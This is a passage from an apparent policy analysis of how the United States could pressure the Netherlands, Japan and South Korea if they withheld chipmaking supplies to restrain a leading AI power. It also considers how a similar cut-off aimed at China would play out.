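Refusing to sell chips would add little pressure at first, because the cut-off would already have made them scarce for everyone. Denying access to models and cloud services would hurt more, and Washington could do it almost immediately. In June 2026, Anthropic shut out all users because it could not check their nationality in real time, according to Brookings. In a longer dispute, American companies would have time to build such checks and could then exclude only Dutch, Japanese and Korean users.

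Financial sanctions could do more damage than tariffs. If the Treasury barred American banks from dealing with SK Hynix or a Japanese chemical company, most large foreign banks would probably stop dealing with it too, to protect their own access to dollars. The company could then struggle to pay suppliers or collect from customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. Washington has reserved its harshest financial measures for adversaries such as Iran. Using them against three major allies would encourage other countries to settle trade in other currencies, but an administration that believed America's lead in AI was at stake might accept that.

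Military protection is the most dangerous subject for all three governments. The United States keeps tens of thousands of troops in Japan and South Korea, and its nuclear forces help protect both countries from China and North Korea. The Netherlands relies on NATO for protection from Russia. All three fly American F-35 fighters, which need American software and spare parts, so their air forces depend on the United States for servicing much as TSMC depends on ASML.

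An American president could apply this pressure without withdrawing any troops. A public remark that the United States might not defend a country withholding its technology could alarm that country's voters and embolden a hostile neighbor the same day. Carrying out the threat would harm American interests far more than making it, because the United States keeps bases in Japan and South Korea partly for its own purposes, including deterring China. Officials in Tokyo and Seoul might therefore judge that Washington was bluffing, but they would have more to lose, since they would be risking a war and American officials only a delay to data centers.

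Washington could also use diplomacy to stop the coalition from forming. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to other governments about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact. According to Brookings, the draft said that membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, and the State Department may never have sent the letter, but the wording is broad enough to cover an agreement among suppliers to restrict the United States.

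The United States could therefore impose some of its harshest measures within days, while the suppliers would need weeks or months to cause serious losses. Their governments would face the greatest political pressure before American companies ran short of anything. Both sides would be hurt before long. Dylan describes a halt in EUV deliveries as "mutually assured destruction at best". American measures against chipmaking would worsen the shortage, so Washington has a reason to begin with tariffs, finance and security, where the suppliers have no comparable response.

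### If the AI leader were China

A cut-off aimed at China would be physically simpler, because the goods go to Chinese factories. The suppliers would not need to withhold supplies from Taiwan or trace chips through other companies' orders. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

But the suppliers have already used much of their power over China. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there, because the Dutch government has withheld export licences since 2019, and the United States restricts China's access to foreign HBM. The main measures left are cutting off photoresist and ending sales of older ASML machines, along with parts and repairs for them. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) says the Dutch government was reportedly preparing in August 2024 to let some licences for servicing and spare parts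 lapse. ASML was still servicing equipment in China in 2026, which leaves much of that threat unused.

Withholding photoresist would probably have the quickest effect. TrendForce reported that a pause in supplies from one Japanese company, Shin-Etsu, reduced the efficiency of China's SMIC by about 20% in 2021. A complete Japanese halt would be far more serious, though China's growing resist industry would soften the effect on older chips. Like a halt in Taiwan, a Japanese halt would also hit factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

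Chinese AI would keep growing even if Chinese chip factories stopped. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled processors equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's output for the whole of 2026 equals less than half of that total. If the three suppliers stopped all of Huawei's production, Chinese developers could still buy, smuggle or rent foreign processors. Closing those routes would require American help.

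Washington would probably give that help gladly. It might also protect the three suppliers from some of the consequences, for example by replacing lost sales or reaffirming its military commitments. China could withhold rare earths, exclude the suppliers' companies from its market and put military pressure on Japan, but it provides no military protection that it could threaten to withdraw. The volunteer's dilemma would be milder with the United States sharing the burden, but Beijing would be less likely to yield, because Chinese leaders would see the demand as part of an American effort to hold their country back and would doubt that accepting limits on AI would restore their supplies.

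Present figures also date from a time when China is behind the United States in AI. To overtake it despite years of restrictions, China would need to have replaced much of the foreign equipment, obtained chips some other way or learned to build leading AI with far fewer chips. In each case, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have less power over China than they have in 2026.
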